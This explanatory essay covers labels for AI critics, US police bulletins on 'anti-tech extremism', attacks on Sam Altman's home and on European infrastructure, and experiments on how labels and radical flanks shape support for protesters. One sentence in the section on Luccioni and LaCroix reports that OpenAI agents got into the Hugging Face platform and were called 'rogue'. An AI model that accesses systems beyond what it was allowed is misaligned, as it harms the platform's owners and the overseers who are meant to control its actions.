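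Supporters of AI have also called their own position pro-human. In *The Most Pro-Human Position on Artificial Intelligence*, Siefring, of the pro-AI group Alliance for the Future, accepts that fears about dignity and work deserve serious attention, but argues that the most pro-human societies adopted new tools and governed them wisely. He gives antibiotics and the printing press as examples, and expects AI to bring earlier diagnoses and personal tutoring to people who could not otherwise afford them. This is a strong argument for particular uses of AI, but a useful tool can still be made unfairly, so it does not answer an illustrator who wants to know why a company could take their pictures without asking.

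The word "human" appeals to both sides of the AI debate. Cambridge Dictionary (2026) chose it as its word of the year, citing a renewed appreciation for human creativity, connection and authenticity. ABC News' *Cambridge Dictionary chooses 'human' as word of the year* (2026) includes a comment from Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates that AI's success should be measured by how much it improves human lives.

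### "Slop" and "clanker"

Critics have their own names for AI and its products. One is "slop", which means low-quality content made with AI, especially when nobody asked for it. Willison wrote a post about the word in May 2024, and Merriam-Webster made it word of the year for 2025. People who like AI can use the word too, since they also dislike search results full of generated junk.

People complain when critics use "slop" for everything made with AI, including work that someone spent days on. At the end of 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked people to get beyond arguments about "slop vs sophistication". Some replied by calling the company "Microslop". Nadella had a commercial reason to object, but using the word this broadly does confuse quality with origin. The experiments with labels suggest that people might have liked some of what they call slop if it had been credited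 to a human.

"Clanker" is an insult for robots and AI programs. It appeared in science fiction writing in 1958, became a soldiers' insult for robots in *Star Wars*, and spread widely online in 2025. That summer the US senator Ruben Gallego used the word to promote a bill that would let customer service callers ask for a human.

The main complaint about "clanker" is that many of the jokes using it imitate racist insults or scenes of segregation, with a robot in place of a Black person, so they can hurt people who know the originals. This complaint does not depend on whether software has feelings. Defenders reply that the word itself demeans no group of people. The blog pondsiders argues more broadly that practising contempt on any target makes people better at it. That psychological claim would need evidence, but the objection to racist jokes would stand even if the claim were false.

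Other insults target AI's users. "Cogsucker", a play on a sexual insult, mocks people who depend on chatbots or form relationships with them. Some of these people are lonely, and few helped decide how companies trained the models or where they built data centres.

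## How security agencies came to write of "anti-tech extremism"

Journalists, AI's critics and the critics' opponents coined or spread most of the names for people who object to AI. But police intelligence analysts also write of "anti-tech extremism", and their choice of words can affect whom officers watch. In late May 2026 the magazine WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centres, the offices where federal, state and local police share intelligence.

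Researchers were using a similar term a year before WIRED's report, when Lubrano (2025) introduced a book about "anti-technology extremism" in *Stop the Machines*. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* traces anti-technology violence back much further and stresses that the people behind it never shared one ideology. The best-known American case is Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who wanted industrial society to collapse and killed three people with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995.

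### What the analysts wrote

The agencies did not all use the same phrase or worry about the same thing.

| Body | Phrase | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau | "anti-tech violent extremist activity" | Unrest and attacks as AI advances over the next five years |
| Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, Philadelphia | "domestic violent extremists" | Attacks on AI data centres near the city |
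| A regional intelligence office in Virginia | "pre-operational planning" | Anti-government extremists watching technology sites |

The new category seems to come from New York. Attack of the Fanboy, a games site that summarised WIRED's findings, notes that the bureau's term does not appear in earlier public guides from DHS or the FBI. Much of the press coverage shortened it to "anti-tech extremism", dropping the word "violent". That word matters because people can pursue extreme aims lawfully. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives the example of Anti-Tech Revolution, a group that wants to dismantle the entire technological system by legal and non-violent means.

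In December 2025, the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, which is part of Philadelphia's police department, sent other fusion centres a bulletin saying that extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres. The analysts acknowledged that they had no specific information about plans to attack any in the area. The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026) quotes the bulletin at length.

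The analysts' evidence came largely from news reports and social media. One person online wanted to "burn down" data centres. An anarchist blog called for a "Butlerian Jihad", a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and told readers to smash their screens. A local Facebook account carried a meme whose creator claimed to feel "morally obligated" to sabotage AI data centres. According to the bulletin, commenters on the meme had discussed a proposed Amazon data centre near Berwick, Pennsylvania, as a "potential target". This is more worrying than the other examples because it concerns a real place. The analysts also cited a DHS report about users of an online forum discussing attacks on data centres with magnets or explosives.

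The bulletin then listed four signs that the threat might be growing in the short term:

- more "disruptive First Amendment activity" against AI data centres (the First Amendment protects speech, assembly and petitions to the government)
- small acts of vandalism
- online calls to boycott or protest against local data centres
- extensive criticism of higher utility bills caused by data centres

Of these, only vandalism is clearly a crime. Residents complain about electricity bills wherever they oppose data centres, so police would find that warning sign in hundreds of American communities and could not use it to identify which ones faced an attack.

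Some of the other documents treated ordinary behaviour as suspicious. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* mentions photography, observing security arrangements and attending demonstrations. A neighbour preparing for a planning hearing might photograph a data centre's gates just as an arsonist might. The material in circulation even included a film about a data centre in Georgia, which SITE Intelligence Group, a private company that tracks extremists online, had flagged in April 2025.

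### Violence against people

The most serious recent case was the attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 10 April 2026. Prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman and threw a Molotov cocktail at the property. It landed on a metal gate and started a small fire, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Moreno-Gama then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told security guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

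The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) describes a document that police found on Moreno-Gama. The document advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, and listed names and addresses. It also discussed "our impending extinction", so the grievance was closer to fear of superhuman AI than to anger about jobs, copyright or data centres.

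The federal charges against Moreno-Gama, announced in April, are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm. The U.S. Department of Justice explained in its complaint that the term "firearm" includes firebombs. California separately charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson. A federal prosecutor said the government would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials.

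Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, Newsday (2026) reported. Defence lawyer Diamond Ward called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). In July, Ward said that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. A preliminary hearing, where a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, was then due on 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). If psychosis was the main cause, the attack is weaker evidence of a violent movement, though a disturbed person can still choose a target because of a political argument.

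Two nights after the firebombing, police arrested two people, aged 23 and 25, over shots fired near Altman's house. OpenAI said the shooting had nothing to do with Altman. The Spectator doubts this and includes the shooting in a "pulse of anti-modernity", but it gives no evidence of a motive, so the shooting should not count as anti-AI violence.

An earlier alarm concerned a possible attack. In November 2025 Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban on AGI and rules out violence, announced that one of its co-founders had assaulted another member in a dispute over money and had renounced nonviolence. Fearing that he might get a weapon and use it against people working at AI companies, the group warned the police. OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside, and the co-founder disappeared.

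### Damage to property

In Europe, attacks have mainly targeted infrastructure. In November 2025 an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI campus at a data centre in Meudon, near Paris, and then issued a statement, according to Lubrano (2026). Lubrano sees this and other recent attacks as a fragmented but converging trend.

In January 2026 saboteurs burned power cables in Berlin, cutting off electricity to tens of thousands of homes. Their statement attacked AI along with the wider "greed for energy", Computer Weekly reported. The mayor, Kai Wegner, called the sabotage terrorism and said it endangered lives. Damage to property can threaten people even when the attackers do not aim at anyone, because a power cut endangers residents who depend on electric breathing machines. The Berlin group objected to much more than AI and did not target data centres, so people who count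 attacks on AI will disagree about whether to include this one.

These cases show that the danger is real, but not how great it is. They range from an alleged attempt to kill one executive to a blackout across part of a city, and the people responsible held different beliefs and apparently did not belong to a common organisation.

### The case for watching, and the objection

Intelligence analysts have to warn of attacks before they happen, and the Philadelphia bulletin came out four months before the firebombing in San Francisco. In the bulletin's favour, The Spectator reported that Moreno-Gama had used the online name "Butlerian Jihadist", which refers to the same fictional war as the blog post the analysts flagged. Police found the list of names and addresses only when they arrested him, so earlier signs might have been useful.

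But "Butlerian Jihad" is a common joke among people who dislike AI. Suppose 100,000 people make this joke or say that someone should burn down a data centre, and five of them mean it. Police who watched all 100,000 would watch about 20,000 harmless people for each dangerous one. They would have a much shorter list if they watched only people who had threatened a named person or tried to buy explosives.

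Sergeant Eric Gripp, a spokesperson for the Philadelphia police, told The Intercept that the bulletins are meant to give "situational awareness" and do not treat lawful activity or protected speech as crimes. The FBI told WIRED that it investigates individuals who commit or intend to commit violence and criminal activity that breaks federal law or threatens national security. Analysts can collect lawful posts without contradicting either statement, because reading and circulating a post is not the same as opening a criminal investigation.

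Civil-liberties lawyers object to agencies collecting this information at all. Spencer Reynolds of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund told WIRED that such reports have long treated protest, or even "simply having strong opinions", as a step towards violence. He also called suspicious-activity reports very unreliable, because they are often vague and let officers see what they want to see. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told The Intercept that the bulletin presented "legitimate, popular political concerns" as a breeding ground for something sinister. He was especially sceptical of its references to chemical and nuclear attacks.

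The category is also too broad. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* criticises the grouping of unlike ideologies. The Philadelphia analysts, for example, put anarchists, white supremacists and people worried about their bills in one bulletin. HSToday links concern about anti-tech extremism to the Zizians, a small American group with an interest in AI risk. The authorities have connected its members to several killings, but the victims included a landlord and a border guard, neither of whom worked on AI. Counting those deaths as anti-tech violence would make AI's critics look more dangerous without evidence that they are.

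The Lowy Institute treats anti-technology extremism as a growing problem, but distinguishes it from PauseAI and Stop AI, which it describes as expressions of genuine public concern that do not necessarily lead to radicalisation. Police could make the same distinction by naming the conduct that worries them, such as "threats against data centres", rather than an opinion.

### Whether talk about AI feeds the violence

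Some researchers think the industry's language contributes to the danger. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, Combs (2026) reports terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage's view that presenting AI as inevitable and disruptive can create desperation. If executives tell people that AI will take their jobs and that nobody can stop it, lawful protest may seem pointless. Lubrano makes a related argument about governments, telling the Guardian that when authorities fail to regulate, "people affected are going to take action" (quoted in AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change*).

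Abrams, a researcher at George Washington University's Program on Extremism, argues for less apocalyptic language and a debate based on facts instead of fear. The advice applies to campaigners as well as companies, since both sometimes say that AI may soon end the world as people know it. The references to extinction in the document from the Altman case fit Abrams's concern better than they fit the idea that people turn violent after losing a job.

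Neither explanation has much evidence behind it yet. Millions of people have heard that AI is inevitable or might kill everyone, and almost none have attacked anybody, so hearing either message cannot be enough to cause violence. Campaigners who believe that extinction is likely cannot be expected to keep quiet about it, but they can describe the danger without calling particular executives murderers, and they can offer people something lawful to do. Opponents of data centres already have hearings and ballots, which often give them what they want. Having these options may make violence less attractive to them, but would hardly satisfy an anarchist cell that rejects the state.

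### Consequences for peaceful critics

Police have collected and shared lawful criticism of AI. They have also reportedly arrested people at public meetings about data centres in several states, including California and New Jersey. But Computing does not connect those arrests to the intelligence reports, and police were arresting disruptive people at council meetings long before anyone wrote of anti-tech extremism. The reporting on the bulletins has not identified anyone prosecutors charged as an extremist for peacefully criticising AI.

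Police have also monitored opponents of Flock cameras, which record passing cars' number plates, according to documents that 404 Media obtained through a public records request. Officers followed the opponents' social media accounts and tried to connect these campaigners with vandals who destroy the cameras. The campaigners object to surveillance, not generative AI, but the case shows how crimes by a few people can draw police attention to others who share only their opinion.

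Critics fear that prosecutors will go further, and there is a precedent in Georgia. Opponents of a police training centre near Atlanta, which they called "Cop City", included peaceful protesters and people who burned construction equipment. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, reports that DHS gave Georgia officials information describing protesters as domestic violent extremists driven by "anti-law enforcement sentiment". The state used the same theme in a 2023 racketeering case against 61 people, and its indictment cited social media activity that the Brennan Center considers mostly political. A judge threw out the racketeering charges in 2025 because the state's attorney general lacked the authority to bring them. By then the defendants had faced the prospect of long prison sentences for about two years.

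Critics of AI have faced nothing comparable, and the comparison is imperfect because some people in that campaign committed arson, while the campaign against AI has been fought mainly at zoning hearings. However, Computing reports that White House officials told federal agencies to look harder at movements they see as hostile to American institutions, capitalism or Christianity. A group that blames capitalism for data centres could fit that description without breaking any law.

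Hetznecker's more immediate worry is that people will speak out less. A resident who learns that police treat complaints about electricity bills as a warning sign may decide not to speak at a hearing. That effect would be hard to measure because people who stay away seldom say why.

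## How labels affect the way critics are seen

Far more people will come across a critic of AI in a headline, a company statement or an online argument than in a police bulletin, and "anti-AI" or "Luddite" may be the first thing they learn about the person. That label could change what they think of the critic, and therefore of the complaint.

A shared label may affect how critics are seen by grouping people with different complaints, so that readers judge them all by the one they remember best. Suppose 40 people speak against a data centre at a public hearing. Thirty-eight talk about water, noise and bills, one claims the computers will read people's thoughts, and one shouts that somebody should burn the place down. If a reporter calls them all "anti-AI protesters" and quotes only the last two, readers will have little idea what the other 38 wanted.

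A label can also turn attention from the claim to the person making it. When people hear that a town's wells may run dry, they are likely to ask whether it is true, but they may ask what is wrong with the critic instead if they hear only that a Luddite objects.

But a shared name can also help critics by showing scattered people that they have allies. The Future of Life Institute's "pro-human" declaration, for example, listed PauseAI alongside unions and Christian groups.

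### One resident, two headlines

Suppose a developer wants to build a 100-megawatt data centre in a small town that relies on an aquifer. A resident who uses a chatbot every day asks the council to refuse permission because cooling the site could take 2.8 million litres of water a day. One newspaper runs the headline "Resident fears data centre will drain town's water", while another runs "Anti-AI resident fights data centre".

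Readers of the first headline can check whether the figure is right, how much the aquifer can supply, and whether the developer could cool the building with air instead. Readers of the second don't know what the resident expects to go wrong or what would fix it. They may assume that the resident also believes that AI training is theft or that machines will kill everyone.

Both newspapers then mention the chatbot. In the first report, this makes the resident more believable because the resident seems to have no general grudge against AI, but in the second it makes the same person look like a hypocrite.

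People like this resident are common. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, cites a survey in which half of US adults used a chatbot. In a Gallup survey, 71% said they would oppose a local data centre. Even if every non-user is an opponent, at least 21% of adults must be both users and opponents (50 + 71 − 100). This is only a rough minimum because the figures come from different surveys.

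### What experiments have tested

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how the label given to an AI critic affects how people judge the complaint. Researchers could easily run one by showing everyone the same objection to a data centre, randomly calling the speaker a "resident", an "anti-AI activist" or a "Luddite", and asking how convincing the objection is. Existing labelling experiments, such as *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), mostly test labels on things AI has made rather than on people who object to AI.

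The closest evidence is indirect because it comes from studies of other causes. The University of Toronto's *Haters* describes research that Nadia Bashir and colleagues published in 2013 on stereotypes of feminists and environmentalists. People tended to think of both groups as militant and eccentric. In one experiment, 62 students read about a "typical" feminist who fitted the stereotype, an "atypical" one who did not, or a person with no stated views on feminism. They then rated the person's traits and said whether they would like to be associated with that person.

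In another experiment, 89 students read an article in favour of women's rights, supposedly by one of these three people. Those who thought a typical feminist had written it were less willing to act on it than those given either of the other authors. Bashir's team found the same pattern for environmentalism among 140 Americans.

These results support the idea that people judge a message partly by who delivers it. But the atypical feminist was also a feminist, and did not put readers off in the same way. The stereotype may therefore matter more than the label. If so, a resident whom a newspaper calls "anti-AI" could overcome the label by coming across as a chatbot user with a question about water. The samples were small, and participants reported only what they intended to do. Stereotypes of activists also vary by group and can be positive, according to SPSP, a society of social psychologists,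 so critics of AI may not have the same image as feminists did in 2013.

Other experiments have examined how a movement's radicals affect support for its moderates. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 participants in total. In the climate change experiment, participants read about two campaign groups. Some read that the first group held peaceful marches, while others read that it damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. In both versions, the second group lobbied and demonstrated peacefully.

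When the first group was violent, people liked it less but liked the peaceful group more, apparently because the peaceful group looked more reasonable by comparison. Average support for the peaceful group was 73.2, compared with 69.3 when both groups were peaceful, a gain of about a seventh of a standard deviation. The experiment on animal rights also found a small gain.

This effect depends on people being able to tell the two groups apart. Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit could shrink or even turn into harm if opponents convince the public that radicals and moderates are one group. They did not test this, but using the same name for both is an obvious way to convince people. A newspaper that uses "anti-AI" both for PauseAI and for the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's house makes it harder for readers to see PauseAI as the moderate alternative. The participants also read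 about both groups within minutes, which makes contrasts easier to notice than in months of scattered news.

Later results are mixed. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments in which people read invented newspaper articles about protests. In the first, 485 participants read about a dispute over sustainable food at a British university, and the presence of radicals raised support for the moderates. In the second, 455 participants read about an American campaign against fracking, and the only effect was to lower support for the radicals. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six further experiments, by a team that included two researchers from the climate study, in which extreme protest made people identify less with the cause.

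The political scientists Jan Zilinsky and Thomas Zeitzoff, writing in DC Journal, described an experiment on AI that tested arguments rather than labels. They showed 1,350 people three pairs of arguments, each pairing one for AI with one against, and asked which was more convincing. There were five arguments on each side. The arguments against AI did slightly better overall, but the most convincing of the ten was that AI would improve medical research and diagnosis.

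A broad label does critics more harm because a company can answer an "anti-AI" critic by citing AI's medical benefits, which people find most persuasive. Zilinsky and Zeitzoff think that sweeping campaigns against technology are unlikely to win many voters, because most people see both benefits and drawbacks in it.

### Andrew Ng and the "anti-AI coalition"

The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote the letter about an "anti-AI coalition" for DeepLearning.AI, which he founded. gu-log's *Andrew Ng Dissects the 'Anti-AI Coalition'* (2026) dates it to late March 2026. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng cites a large British study of messages meant to alarm people about AI. It found that warnings of human extinction had largely failed, while messages about AI in warfare and environmental harm worked better, and messages about job losses and harm to children moved people to act. Ng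 expected campaigners to switch to the messages that worked.

Ng accepts that all these subjects deserve serious attention but objects to one-sided use of them, including by large AI companies that call AI dangerous in order to block free models that compete with their own. Ng compares this with oil companies that spread fear of nuclear power and so, in Ng's account, caused millions of deaths from air pollution. The letter suggests judging critics by whether they hold a consistent position or promote whatever worries the public at the moment.

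If a single organisation warned of extinction last year and talks only about water this year, people may fairly ask why. Ng applies the same test to a coalition, where it doesn't work. A union worries about jobs, a parent about children and a resident about an aquifer, and each may have held the same view for years. By calling them "the anti-AI coalition", Ng makes different people with steady complaints look like one group that keeps changing its argument.

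Campaigners test their messages. In an article summarised by the newsletter Ben's Bites, the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt accused two groups, the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory, of doing this to spread panic. The groups had found that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. Companies and political parties routinely test their wording too. Campaigners can choose a message because it is effective and still believe it, so the fact that a message was tested doesn't show whether it is true.

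None of the groups Ng criticises seems to have answered the letter directly, but people who campaign on AI risk have answered similar charges. Wilson, who researches how to communicate about AI safety, says the aim is to build a movement large enough to make governments slow AI development until researchers can show it is safe, not to spread panic. Wilson thinks companies will not slow down voluntarily. Wilson openly admits that persuasion is the goal, but would not call it propaganda.

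*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) responds to claims that warnings about AI are a "bought-and-paid-for" campaign. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to reach the public, and that people should be sceptical of any powerful interest group, but argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the accusation for their own reasons. The campaigner Brendan Steinhauser goes further in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, saying that OpenAI's actions against critics were meant "to silence critics, to intimidate them". Each side therefore accuses the other of running a hidden campaign. It is useful to know who pays for a message, but that doesn't show whether its claims are true, for example that data centres raise electricity bills.

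### A marketing problem or a warning

Some executives think the public would like AI more if companies described it better. After the November elections, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt said, "Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits". He thought AI companies talked too much about the negatives, which people remembered more easily. TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem* replied that millions of people had used ChatGPT and Gemini and could appreciate the benefits while disliking other effects.

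Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a 6,500-word essay about AI's promise and found it surprising that many AI developers were "so filled with doom". Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*, mocks this approach, saying that executives treat anger about data centres and corporate power as a problem of "trust" that a little showmanship can solve.

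Schmidt is right that messages can change opinions. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, one favourable paragraph considerably improved people's view of AI's effect on the environment. But better advertising would not solve problems with residents' water supply, and unfamiliarity with AI's benefits cannot explain most opposition to data centres, since heavy AI users in Annenberg's survey opposed a local one as often as light users did.

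Other people in the industry treat the backlash as a warning. Digital Native's *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, written by an investor, offers some marketing advice, such as emphasising cancer detection and keeping venture capitalists out of advertisements. But it also blames Silicon Valley for "bulldozing over a skeptical public" and predicts that the resentment will eventually hurt the industry. It recommends acknowledging job losses and pushing for funds to retrain workers.

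Companies have also begun to change their offers. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ не може завоювати прихильність людей*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that developers were promising local jobs and investment in clean water to win approval for data centres. One project in Louisiana came with $50,000 bonuses for teachers. These concessions respond to some complaints but may only buy off others, since a bonus for teachers does not reduce noise. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warns that technology companies will go to great lengths to improve their reputations and avoid accountability.

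### Does protest against "AI" help the companies?

Luccioni and LaCroix argue that much of the hostility to AI helps the industry, whereas Schmidt assumes that hostility harms it. They begin by noting that "AI" can mean a method, a model, a product, an industry or a hypothetical future machine, and that no agreed definition covers them all. A small program that detects tumours and a language model that needs a data centre are both called AI, but they use very different amounts of resources.

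Luccioni and LaCroix also argue that people who protest against "AI" speak as if it were a single thing with tendencies of its own. Companies like to present it the same way, as one powerful and increasingly independent agent. Protesters who say that AI will destroy civilisation therefore support the companies' claims about how powerful their product is, which helps the companies attract investment and ask for special rules. Talk of an independent agent also hides the people who make the decisions. Luccioni and LaCroix complain that after agents developed by OpenAI got into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, people discussed the agents' "rogue" behaviour when they should have discussed the company's security failures.

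The companies can use the same vagueness when they promise benefits. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2026 that the world would use much more fossil fuel for a few years, but people who wanted a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply, much as Beyond Fossil Fuels did, that most programs useful against climate change are not generative.

This part of their argument is convincing, and it gives critics a good reason to name the product or practice they object to. But they go too far in concluding that any policy meant to govern "AI" must fail because the word has no single meaning. Governments regulate "medical devices", which include both bandages and pacemakers, by setting different rules for different risks.

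Luccioni and LaCroix's paper is theoretical and does not measure the claim that protest strengthens the companies' picture of AI. The idea is also older than their paper. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute dismissed earlier warnings of extinction as "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test, and analysed answers from 815 Americans. Participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. One version described the systems as if they were agents. For example, it said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", where the other version said that nobody understood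 "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before and after reading, on subjects such as who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether humans might lose control of it.

The wording made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, they favoured "no effect" on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. People who read about AI described as an agent did not blame its developers any less.

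A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society much more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Again, they did not shift blame away from developers, and the result on losing control was inconclusive. They also described a chatbot in more human terms, as Luccioni and LaCroix would predict. The paper calls the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor is only 2.7, which researchers usually consider weak. It means the data were 2.7 times as likely if there was an effect as if there was none.

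The experiment slightly supports the idea that alarm makes people talk about AI as an agent, but does not support the idea that alarm protects companies from blame. The test was limited because participants read for less than an hour, whereas Luccioni and LaCroix are concerned with years of public debate. The articles also came from people warning about AI, not from protesters, and nobody asked investors what they thought the companies were worth.

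Executives like Schmidt and Zuckerberg would also have less reason to complain about gloomy talk if it were good marketing. They may be wrong about their interests, and talk that alarms the public could still excite investors, but their complaints suggest that the industry has no common plan to profit from fear.

The argument also applies only to protest that treats AI as one thing, such as a placard reading "Stop AI". It does not apply to a strike over scripts, a copyright suit or a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts, and Luccioni and LaCroix themselves describe strikes, lawsuits and moratoriums as direct responses to concrete harms. Their description of the public mood as a "moral panic" may even create the problem they want to avoid, because readers who notice only the word "panic" may conclude that the critics have no case, although Luccioni and LaCroix call people's anxieties genuine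 and justified.

### Does blunt criticism cost credibility?

The blogger Peter Coffin does use the phrase that way. In *Anti-AI's Cultural Moment Is Over*, Coffin (2026) writes that "the AI moral panic is nearing its end" because hostile critics are losing their moral authority. The essay describes a person who posted a joke picture in a Facebook group for a television comedy. Others decided that AI had made the picture, and one, by Coffin's account, told the person to kill themselves. The picture was actually an old promotional photograph with a sign added. Coffin believes people have come to accept such cruelty as moral conviction, but acknowledges that not all opponents of AI behave this way.

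That abuse is indefensible, but a few incidents cannot show that the public is turning away from AI's critics. The day after Coffin's essay appeared, voters decided against data centres in 40 of 41 local votes, and most of those voters had probably never seen an argument about a Facebook meme.

Meiert argues that critics who never admit any benefit of AI imply that everyone who uses it is a fool, and that because this is so unlikely, readers conclude that the critic is incompetent or malicious. Meiert advises critics to respect people who find AI useful and to propose something more specific than a complete ban.

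Critics can also lose credibility by underestimating AI. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) complains that left-wing writers have convinced themselves that AI is something to hate, mock and ignore. The novelist Cory Doctorow, for example, called it a "spicy autocomplete machine". Kagan-Kans thinks such dismissal was perhaps defensible in 2023, when chatbots were more like toys, but now leaves the left with little influence over a technology that could change billions of lives. People who call AI useless also find it harder to explain why it threatens jobs. They can reply that employers sometimes replace good workers with worse machines, but that argument weakens as the machines improve.

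Nobody seems to have tested Meiert's claim on critics of AI, but the animal rights experiment by Simpson and colleagues is relevant. It varied the first group's demands as well as its tactics. A group that wanted to end all use of animals for food received an average support rating of 2.5, compared with 4.5 for one that wanted better conditions on farms and less meat-eating. Demanding a total ban did not reduce support for the moderate group, so a blunt campaign may lose support without harming its more cautious allies.

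Defenders of blunt opposition reply that the companies started the argument. In *Brace yourself for the AI public relations blitz*, Branch (2026) points out that executives spent years warning that AI would replace jobs and might threaten humanity, and told artists that machines trained on their work would outperform them. If people are angry because they understood what the companies told them, asking critics to balance every complaint with praise unfairly burdens those with the most to lose.

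This is a good defence of anger, but angry criticism can also be specific. An illustrator can call unlicensed training theft, without praising chatbots, and still say which company did it and what it should pay. The ballot campaigns against data centres were similarly specific, so their victories do not show that voters would support an equally blunt campaign against AI as a whole.
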